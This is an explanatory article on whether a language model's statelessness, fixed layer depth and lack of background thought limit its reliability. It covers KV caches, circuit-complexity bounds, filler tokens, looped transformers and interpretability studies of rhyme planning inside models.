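# Whether a language model's lack of background thought and multi-step planning limits its reliability

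## What persists in a language model between questions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that call such a network repeatedly, adding one more piece to the answer each time. The network does nothing between calls. Critics have long argued that such a system's answers are less reliable because it has no background thought, no memory of what it settled a moment ago and no plan for the sentence it is writing. These objections rest on different facts about how the system works, so one can be right even if another is wrong.

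### How the next word comes out

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. Common words are usually one token each, and rare words are usually split into several. The network's learning is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. In a forward pass, the network runs the text so far through its layers once and produces a probability for each possible next token.

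Inside the pass every token has its own list of numbers, a vector, which each layer updates in two moves. The first is attention, through which a token draws on the tokens before it. Fixed matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and the token at position *t* collects a weighted sum of the values up to its own position:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

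Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. An earlier token gets more weight when its key matches the query well. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, another fixed matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

A program then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the token to the end of the text and runs another pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes.

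The context window is the maximum length of text that a pass can draw on. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as the model's "working memory" and gives its size as up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the estimate in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The operator's instructions, the conversation, any documents and the answer in progress all share that space. Using more of it costs more money, and accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot.

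### The stored keys and values

A running model does keep one thing that looks like a private memory, called the KV cache. Each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and since those do not change, the server stores them instead of recomputing them on each pass. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model with 4 billion weights, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token and passes 100 megabytes over a 20-turn conversation (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). If a model carried along unspoken conclusions, the cache would be the place to look for them.

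However, the text and the weights determine everything in the store, so anyone who has both can rebuild it. Qasim and colleagues argue this layer by layer. A key or a value is the token's vector at that layer, rescaled and multiplied by a fixed matrix. Keys are also rotated by an amount that depends only on the token's position. The token's vector is computed by fixed operations from the vectors one layer down. The starting vectors at the bottom come from a table in the weights that assigns one to each token.

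In tests on six open models of between 135 million and 4 billion weights, the rebuilt keys and values matched the stored ones bit for bit. With the cache removed altogether, the models produced the same 30 tokens under greedy decoding. In layers that look back only over a sliding window of recent text, rebuilding a key also requires the token's position within the window, but that position records no decision. The tested models are tiny by current standards, but the argument depends on their architecture, not their size. For its commercial models, Anthropic promises in *Prompt caching*, a page for developers who call Claude directly, that the response will be identical to the one they would get without the cache.

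Rounding errors aside, the earlier text and the weights therefore determine everything except which token the program picks, and that token then becomes part of the text. If the conversation so far leaves two options open, no record exists of which one the model will choose until the program picks a token that decides between them. Files saved by a program can also carry a choice forward, and they too reach the model through its context window.

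### One question, from arrival to answer

When a programmer types a question half an hour into a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the program sends a new request containing the standing instructions, the project notes, every earlier message and tool result, and finally the new question. It has to resend all of this because the model "doesn't remember anything between requests", according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code. The server compares the start of the request with text it has recently processed. Where the two match exactly, it reuses the stored keys and values and runs only the rest through the layers. A change near the top of the request forces it to recompute everything after the change. Once the request is processed, the model generates the answer with one pass per token, until it produces a token that marks the end.

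After the model finishes a reply, no process keeps working on the question. The conversation's keys and values stay in the server's memory for at least five minutes, or an hour at a higher price, and each reuse restarts that period. The server then deletes them. If the user returns after that, the first reply is slower because the server has to process the whole conversation again, but the gap does not affect the reply's content.

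OpenAI describes the same arrangement in its documentation, where each request is "independent and stateless". It will store a conversation for a developer and insert it before every new message, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, *f*(*p*) → *a*, so any state that the next call needs must go into the next prompt.

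Products that seem to remember their users do so by saving text and adding it to the model's input later. A preference stated on Tuesday still applies on Thursday because the model wrote a note and a program inserted it before Thursday's first message. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the program has the model summarize it and replaces the history with the summary, a step called compaction.

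Programs can also call a model while nobody is waiting. Claude Code can compact a long conversation that its user has left idle. Developers can send a request with the output limit set to zero to compute the keys and values before any user arrives. In both cases, a program that someone set up makes the call, and the model is idle again when the call ends.

### Where the complaint came from, and what it runs together

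In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an early and influential study of OpenAI's GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft were impressed by the model but found it weak at planning and short of working memory. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bubeck's team reported failures in arithmetic, summarization, and writing poems and stories. *Semformer* (2024) says the team suspected that the cause was "linear thinking" in next-token prediction.

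In the simplest example, a model that must give the value of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 as its next token has to compute 28 and 64 and add them within a single forward pass, without writing either product down. This limitation is dated, because GPT-4 is several generations old. Current models can write out their working before they answer, so later passes can read 28 and 64 as tokens.

In a lecture at Columbia, the computer scientist Yann LeCun called training on the next word "kind of a hack" and said that current language models cannot plan (Columbia Engineering, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*). He also argues that small errors accumulate over a long answer. In a later talk, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion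 dollars to build systems that instead use models of the world learned from video, audio and other noisy data.

The essayist Gwern Branwen introduced background thought to the argument in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), where he looked for reasons why models produced so little that was new. He named two missing faculties, "continual learning" and "continual thinking." Models lack the first because their weights are frozen, so they don't retain what they process. Human researchers have the second because they keep processing their thoughts while doing something else, and even while asleep. Branwen proposed a background loop to give models continual thinking.

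Bubeck, LeCun and Branwen were not describing the same absence. The popular complaint mixes three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The model computes nothing between questions. This is correct, as the programmer's lunch break shows, but it is a fact about when programs call the model. A timer would change it.

2. The model carries no private state forward, meaning information that it has settled on but that does not appear in the visible conversation, such as the secret number in a guessing game. This holds for anything that it has not written down. Written reasoning that the user never sees is another matter, because it is text and a program can keep it. On recent Claude models Anthropic leaves earlier reasoning in the context window by default, while on older ones it strips that reasoning out; OpenAI hands it to the developer in encrypted form to send back with the next request.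 So the claim is right about some products and settings and wrong about others.

3. The model does not plan. This concerns what goes on while an answer is being produced, and it follows from neither of the other claims. A network that sat idle all night may still have a rhyme word ready before it begins the line. One that ran all night may still have no idea where its sentence is going.

Confusing a lack of memory between calls with errors in tracking state leads people to the wrong fix. Van Duijn and colleagues, citing experiments from 2024 and 2025, describe models that play a board game against themselves while pieces appear and disappear between moves. If the list of moves is in the context window, the model still has the information it needs but works out the current position incorrectly, which can look like forgetting. The textbook therefore treats this as a separate problem from the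 lack of memory between calls, and its remedy is an ordinary program that keeps track of the state.

The planning claim also has a logical gap, which Bachmann and Nagarajan set out. They quote the view of a language model as an "impressive improv artist" and then point to the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(r_1,r_2,\ldots)=\prod_i P(r_i\mid r_1,\ldots,r_{i-1})$$

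The identity holds even for text whose author worked out the ending first. A perfect next-token predictor for that author would have to give the opening words the right probabilities, which depend on where the text is heading. Whether training produces such a predictor is a separate question. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who side with the sceptics, built a simple path-finding task and found that small models they trained in the standard way failed it. Researchers have since found representations of later words inside working models, which is more direct evidence than either argument.

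There are roughly three views on language models' lack of background thought and multi-step planning. LeCun considers it a basic limit that no further work on text prediction will remove. Branwen considers it largely an engineering gap, since weights do not have to stay frozen and a background loop "wouldn't be hard" to write, only expensive to run. A third view, which the chain-rule argument supports, is that this criticism is partly wrong about how models work, because a model can output words one at a time without choosing them one at a time.

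### What counts as reliable

Which view is right matters to users only through its effect on the answers, and an average score leaves out much of what they need to know. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly, but one always fails the same 20% while the other fails each question one time in five, at random. If every question is asked five times, the first system answers 80% of them correctly all five times, and the second does so for only about 33% (0.8⁵).

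In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a measure that separates the two. They run each task several times, find the share *p* of runs that succeed, and compute (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The score is the average of these values over all tasks.

For the steady system, every share is 0 or 1, so each term is 1 and the score is 1.0. For the erratic system, the shares settle near 0.8 given enough runs, and the score is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. A higher score is not always better. A user of the steady system can learn which questions not to ask it, but repeating a question will never help. With the erratic system, taking the majority answer from five tries would raise accuracy from 80% to about 94%, provided the errors are independent.

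Reliability means how dependably a system gives correct and consistent results over repeated runs, rewordings and long tasks, as distinct from its best or average score. Rabanser and colleagues also count whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models ran as agents, in programs that let them take actions and see the results. One set of tasks involved web research and files, and the other involved customer service. Over those two years accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all in the open-ended research tasks.

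Statelessness contributes to inconsistent answers. A person who hears the same question twice can repeat the earlier answer, but a model in a new session has no earlier answer to repeat. It has to work from the same text again, and it often reaches a different answer. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it, and outcomes still varied from run to run. Servers round their sums slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling. That is enough to change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge.

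Their customer-service set had only 26 tasks, they tried one agent program per benchmark, and there are already newer models than the latest ones they tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two of their comparisons between models are still suggestive. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to tackle a task. Models that reason in writing before they answer were generally more reliable than those that do not, though reliability improved less than accuracy.

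## How much a model can compute before its first word

A model that has to answer at once must work everything out in the forward pass that produces the answer's first token. Results move only forward through the layers. If layer 10 works out that 7 × 4 is 28, layer 11 can use the 28, but layer 9 has already run. When each step of a calculation needs the previous step's result, the model can therefore do only a few steps per layer, and its designers fix the number of layers before training.

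A longer question gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but neither a longer nor a harder question gives it more layers. The model uses the same stack of layers to finish "The capital of France is" as to start answering a competition problem.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The design described so far, with attention and a feed-forward network in every layer, is usually called a transformer. Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a majority gate when more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

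TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with the same depth for every input length and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. Solving these problems may take a lot of work, but that work can be done in a fixed number of rounds. They include adding or multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved. The central result is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without intermediate text, can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with majority gates. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small equivalent circuit, then stacks the circuits in layer order. Since the number of layers doesn't change with the input, neither does the depth of the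 stack. The circuits need majority gates because attention has to average over all *n* tokens. The result also assumes that the model stores its numbers with about log *n* bits. The bound would not hold for a model with unlimited precision, which no computer can provide.

The theorem is proven, but what it rules out in practice depends on conjectures. TC0 lies inside NC1, which *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines by circuits whose gates take a limited number of inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 lies inside PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists believe that PTIME is much larger than TC0, but when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, nobody had proved that the two differ. If the two were equal, the theorem would not rule out any problem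 in PTIME.

The theorem is also about inputs of unlimited length. A network that must fail on some very long input may still handle every input a user would type, so it matters how fast the required depth grows with input length.

### Following five cups

Suppose a performer hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups repeatedly. Working out where the ball ends up requires combining all the swaps into a single rearrangement. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) cites a 1986 result that this problem is NC1-complete for five or more items, which means it is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow every series of swaps, however long, and answer immediately.

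The obvious way to track the ball takes one step per swap. If the ball starts in place 1 and the performer swaps places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, the ball moves to 2, then 3, then 4, then 5.

A quicker method merges the swaps in pairs, which doesn't require knowing where the ball is. Together, the first two swaps move the contents of place 1 to place 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2. The last two move 3 to 5, 4 to 3, and 5 to 4. Neither merge depends on the other's result, so the network can do both at the same time. A second round combines the two results. The ball goes from 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 5. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so four swaps take two rounds and 1,024 swaps take ten.

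Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out this kind of merging. For a chain of *n* moves, they need at most

$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers. That comes to 17 layers for 8 moves, 29 for 64 and 45 for 1,024. A model with 32 layers, typical of small open models, has enough for 64 moves, and one with 80 layers has enough for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.) On this reckoning, the depth limit would hardly ever trouble a large model.

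However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what training finds, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small models of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves. Each move was one of the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. They recorded how far into a sequence each model could go while still getting at least 95% of the answers right. The best models at each depth fitted the line

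$$\text{layers}=4.8\log_2 n-15.8$$

so doubling the length of the chain took about five more layers, close to the four in the proof. By this fit, 6 layers reach about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. Making the vectors longer helped far less. At a depth of 6 layers, doubling their length bought only about seven more moves.

These models were trained only on this task. A chat model learns from text in which long series of swaps are rare, so it may not have learned to merge them in pairs. If it follows the swaps one at a time, layer by layer, it will lose track of the ball after far fewer swaps than the formula suggests. It will still name a cup, as quickly as it does when it is right.

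### Three minutes of human work

Few real questions are pure chains like this one, so the theory can't predict how much a model gets right when it answers at once. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) They tested 14 models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to its GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

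The result is a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, Ward and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time that a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. To take an invented case, a model with a horizon of 3 minutes and a β of 1 would get 75% of one-minute questions right and 25% of nine-minute ones. It would reach 90% only on questions that take a person 20 seconds, which matters to anyone who wants reliable answers and not just a fair chance of one.

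GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about 3 minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The interval is wide because it accounts for chance variation in the benchmarks, questions and model runs, which Ward and colleagues randomly resampled 10,000 times, and for estimated error in the human times.

The human times are the least reliable part of the measurement. They are meant to be the average times for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times after seeing examples of real ones. The trend stayed about the same when they kept only the questions with measured times, and when they dropped any single model.

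They checked the result using a measure of difficulty that doesn't involve people. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing, attempted each question eight times, and they measured difficulty by the length of its shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 got half the questions right when o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571).

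GPT-5.5 does not necessarily go through 1,500 tokens' worth of steps inside one pass. It may recall a fact that o3-mini had to derive, or work on several parts of a problem at once. Some of the questions test only factual recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. But models trained to reason first may perform below their ability when forced to answer immediately, so Ward and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

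In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems and had it estimate how long each would take a strong high school student. When the model saw the problem five times and then had to answer at once, it solved about half of those it had estimated at three to four minutes. It found the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which is just 7 × 5 × 3, but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, which requires working through cases.

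Agents that reason in writing have improved faster than models that answer at once. Ward and colleagues compare their trend for the latter with an earlier estimate of 182 days per doubling for agents on software tasks. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning rather than from what a model can do in a single pass. If the slower trend continues, models that answer at once will manage tasks that take a human about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

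### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Putting meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer gives the model more positions to compute at. Each dot has its own vector in every layer, which can use information from the question and the dots before it. The position that produces the answer can then use information from all the dots. The dots do not add layers, though, so a result computed at a dot in layer 20 is available to the answer only from layer 21 on.

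Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can, in principle, use filler dots before its answer to do extra computation. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million weights to decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The model learned to do this perfectly with dots before the answer, but failed without them even after five times as much training. It can use each dot to add one pair of strings, and the next layer can then check for a third string that brings the sum to zero.

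Learning to use the dots was difficult. The model had to train on written solutions that split the work into independent pairs, and solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, the commercial models of the time, gained nothing from filler on standard benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues also pointed out that any model stays within TC0 as long as the number of filler tokens is polynomial in the length of the question.

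Later models do benefit from filler text, even without special training. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems when it answered immediately and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Dots and 300 words of dummy Latin worked about as well, and stating the problem five times also gave 51%. Repetition may also help because a model can attend only to earlier text. It processes the start of the first copy before it has seen the end, but every word in a second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

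The benefit varies widely between models. Greenblatt also generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each and had the models answer them immediately. The table shows the percentage of 600 of these problems that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Question only | Counting to 100 added | Question stated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
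| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

Filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, while repetition helped it more than any other model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The changes for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. Very long filler often undid part of the gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models and likewise found the largest improvements in the Gemini 3 and Claude Opus families and no significant improvement in GLM-5. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on one task, multiplying four-digit numbers, where its accuracy rose from 98.5% without filler to 100% with it.

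These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lengthens the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3 for models able to use it. When allowed 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the same competition problems.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models to see what the filler positions do. One of their tasks was a chain of equations. For example, given that *ab* is 51 and *da* is 2*ab* − 21, the model has to find 3*da* − 79, which means computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3 had gained nothing significant on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the model.

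Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate numbers by taking vectors from the middle of the network and converting them into token probabilities, as if they came from the last layer. Without filler, the numbers all appeared at the position of the answer, with the early ones in lower layers and the result in higher layers. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread out over the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each number appeared just before the model wrote it down. So filler gives the model more positions to compute in, but still only a single pass through the layers, as the theory predicts.

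The model's answer does depend on what the filler positions hold. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values at those positions from one problem into another. In the chains of equations, this changed the answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the problem they were copied from. In a different task, the model had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually readable at the filler positions, but their sum was not.

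Some researchers build the extra positions into training. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models trained with a pause token, which has no meaning and only gives them time to compute. Brauer and colleagues report that pause tokens improved results across several benchmarks when used from the start of training, but gave mixed results when added only in a later stage.

### Running the layers again

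To lengthen the chain of steps itself without writing anything, a model has to send its vectors through the layers more than once. A looped transformer does this by applying the same block of layers *F* over and over to the vectors **h**:

$$\mathbf h_{r+1}=F(\mathbf h_r)$$

Running a block of four layers eight times gives the depth of 32 layers with the weights of four. A related method, Coconut, takes the vector that would normally determine the next token and feeds it back in as the next input, without picking a word. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) treats Coconut as an early example of latent reasoning, which means working through intermediate steps as vectors instead of text. A model that reasons this way carries forward intermediate results that no one can read in the conversation. The text and the weights still determine these results, as they do the contents of the KV cache.

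Xu and Sato compare loops with written steps. Any calculation can be drawn as a graph in which each node depends on the results of certain earlier nodes. A model that writes its steps handles roughly one node at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size of the graph. A looped model, if its vectors are large enough, can handle all the nodes at one level together, so the number of loops grows with the graph's depth. Xu and Sato also trained small models of both kinds and measured their accuracy. Except for the 64 rearrangements, the problems were of size 32 or smaller.

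| Loops or written steps | Combining 64 rearrangements | Finding whether two points in a network connect | Evaluating an arithmetic expression | Counting the edits between two strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 written steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
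| 16 written steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 written steps | 100 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 written steps | 100 | 100 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

Combining rearrangements is the same task as the cups problem. Merging 64 moves in pairs takes six rounds, and the looped model's accuracy rose from chance to perfect between four and six loops. The model that wrote out its steps needed more than 16.

Merrill and Sabharwal compare loops with written steps theoretically. A transformer can combine a sequence of rearrangements of any length if its number of loops grows with log *n*, where *n* is the input length, but it remains within TC0 if it instead takes a number of written steps that grows only that fast. Even with log *n* loops, it cannot evaluate every circuit unless two other complexity classes, which theorists expect to differ, are the same. With polynomially many written steps, it can solve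 every problem in PTIME.

Comparing loops with written steps by number of iterations favours loops, because each loop involves more arithmetic. A loop recomputes the vectors at every position, while a written step computes one new position and reads the rest from the cache. Xu and Sato argue that the user waits about as long for a loop as for a written step, since chips can do many calculations at once.

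Written steps also let a model use randomness, which no number of loops provides. Because sampling picks tokens at random, a model that writes can run methods based on random trials, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has by testing random candidates. Xu and Sato prove that written steps can compute some quantities that looping can't. Their proof relies on the unproved assumption that some counting problems have fast approximate solutions only if randomness is allowed.

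Looped models trained on ordinary text show smaller gains than those seen in these exercises. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, picked the right ending for a short description of an everyday scene 58.5% of the time with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Each doubling of the loops nearly halved its speed, from 726 tokens per second to 380 and then 201.

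A fairer test of looping compares models with the same total depth and training data. In one comparison, a block of 12 layers run twice averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for 24 separate layers, but the looped model was worse at predicting ordinary text. At the same total depth, smaller blocks repeated more times scored between half a point above the separate layers and 4.5 points below them. Le and colleagues conclude that reusing layers can improve reasoning but that too much reuse cancels the benefit.

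The looped language models released so far are small, at 1 to 3.5 billion weights according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). The largest results come from adding loops to existing models. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) did this with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 30 billion weights and compared them with the same models fine-tuned without loops. At twice the computation, the looped versions did better on every benchmark, and the 4-billion model with loops had a higher average score than the 8-billion model without them. The looped models still wrote out their reasoning, so the loops added to written reasoning without replacing it.

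But the advantage shrank as the models grew, and in a 1.7-billion-parameter model the gains levelled off after about five loops. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit of extra loops at answer time as unreliable, so running more of them on a hard question may not improve the answer.

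## Whether models plan ahead inside the network

A model can write the second line of a rhyming couplet word by word, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it can choose a rhyme before the line begins and pick the earlier words to lead up to it. Both methods produce one token at a time and may result in the same poem, so researchers have to examine the vectors inside the network to find out which one a model uses.

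Studies of internal planning test whether representations of later words form inside the network and affect the words it writes now. Some studies show only that these representations form.

### Reading a later word and changing it

The simplest way to look for later words is probing. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of the model's vectors **h** and predicts something about what the model will write later. A linear probe computes

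$$\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf h+\mathbf b)$$

which gives a probability for each candidate word. Researchers fit *W* and **b** on examples where they already know what the model wrote, then test the probe on new ones. If it does well, the vector contained the information.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained slightly larger probes on eight open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The probes used only vectors from the prompt, before the model had written anything. They did better than chance at predicting how long the response would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would take and which animal would appear in a story. They could also predict which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question, even though it had to explain its reasoning before answering.

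Dong and colleagues call this planning, but a probe can predict a model's later output even when the model hasn't planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model needs only the last number to produce the next. Probes can also detect information that the network never uses.

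Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information in its vectors. The researcher changes a vector while the model is running and checks whether the later output changes as predicted. In activation patching, the new vector comes from another run. For example, the researcher runs the model on a line ending in "fear", saves a vector, pastes it into a run where the line ends in "fright" instead, and checks whether the next line now rhymes with "fear". In steering, the researcher takes a direction that represents a word or sound and adds it to the vector, or subtracts it to suppress that word or sound.

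Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and, because of that, write "Austin" after "is". But it would have written "is" anyway, so this is only forward planning.

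### "Rabbit" at the line break

The best-known test is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a helper network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, which are units that are inactive on most text and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced which ones contributed to a particular output word.

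The prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet, followed by the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Picking the most probable token each time, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "rabbit", much of the path went through the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, with cues about sound and meaning coming together at the last word. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later helped to produce the word itself. Both candidates were active at that point, so the last word was not yet fixed.

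The tracing relies on the helper network, which copies the model imperfectly, so the researchers checked the result by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", testing one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

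The planned word also shaped the middle of the line, which is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The "rabbit" features supported comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison and gave the line a form that suited "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into the model, which ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model injected with "rabbit" wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." The line didn't rhyme with the first, but it still made sense.

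"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the helper network used to identify features lacked the right ones, or the model doesn't always plan. The paper's published examples were chosen from successes, and it estimates that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a later method to convert vectors into written descriptions. These descriptions show Claude Opus 4.6 preparing to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reaches that word. This extends the finding to a much newer model, though describing a vector, like probing it, is a way of reading it, not of intervening on it.

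### Where other models keep the rhyme

Outside researchers can't intervene in Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the tokens after it.

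They then used patching to test whether the models relied on that information. For some of their models, the table shows what percentage of 100 second lines took on the other rhyme when they replaced the vectors in every layer at a single position.

| Model (billions of weights) | Replaced at the first line's last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 76 | 1 |
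| Gemma 3 (12) | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 75 | 2 |

Only the Gemma model with 27 billion weights used the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30, five attention heads (separate units that each carry out the attention step) copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. In the other models, the information was readable at the line break but had almost no effect on the rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model with 70 billion weights showed no such effect.

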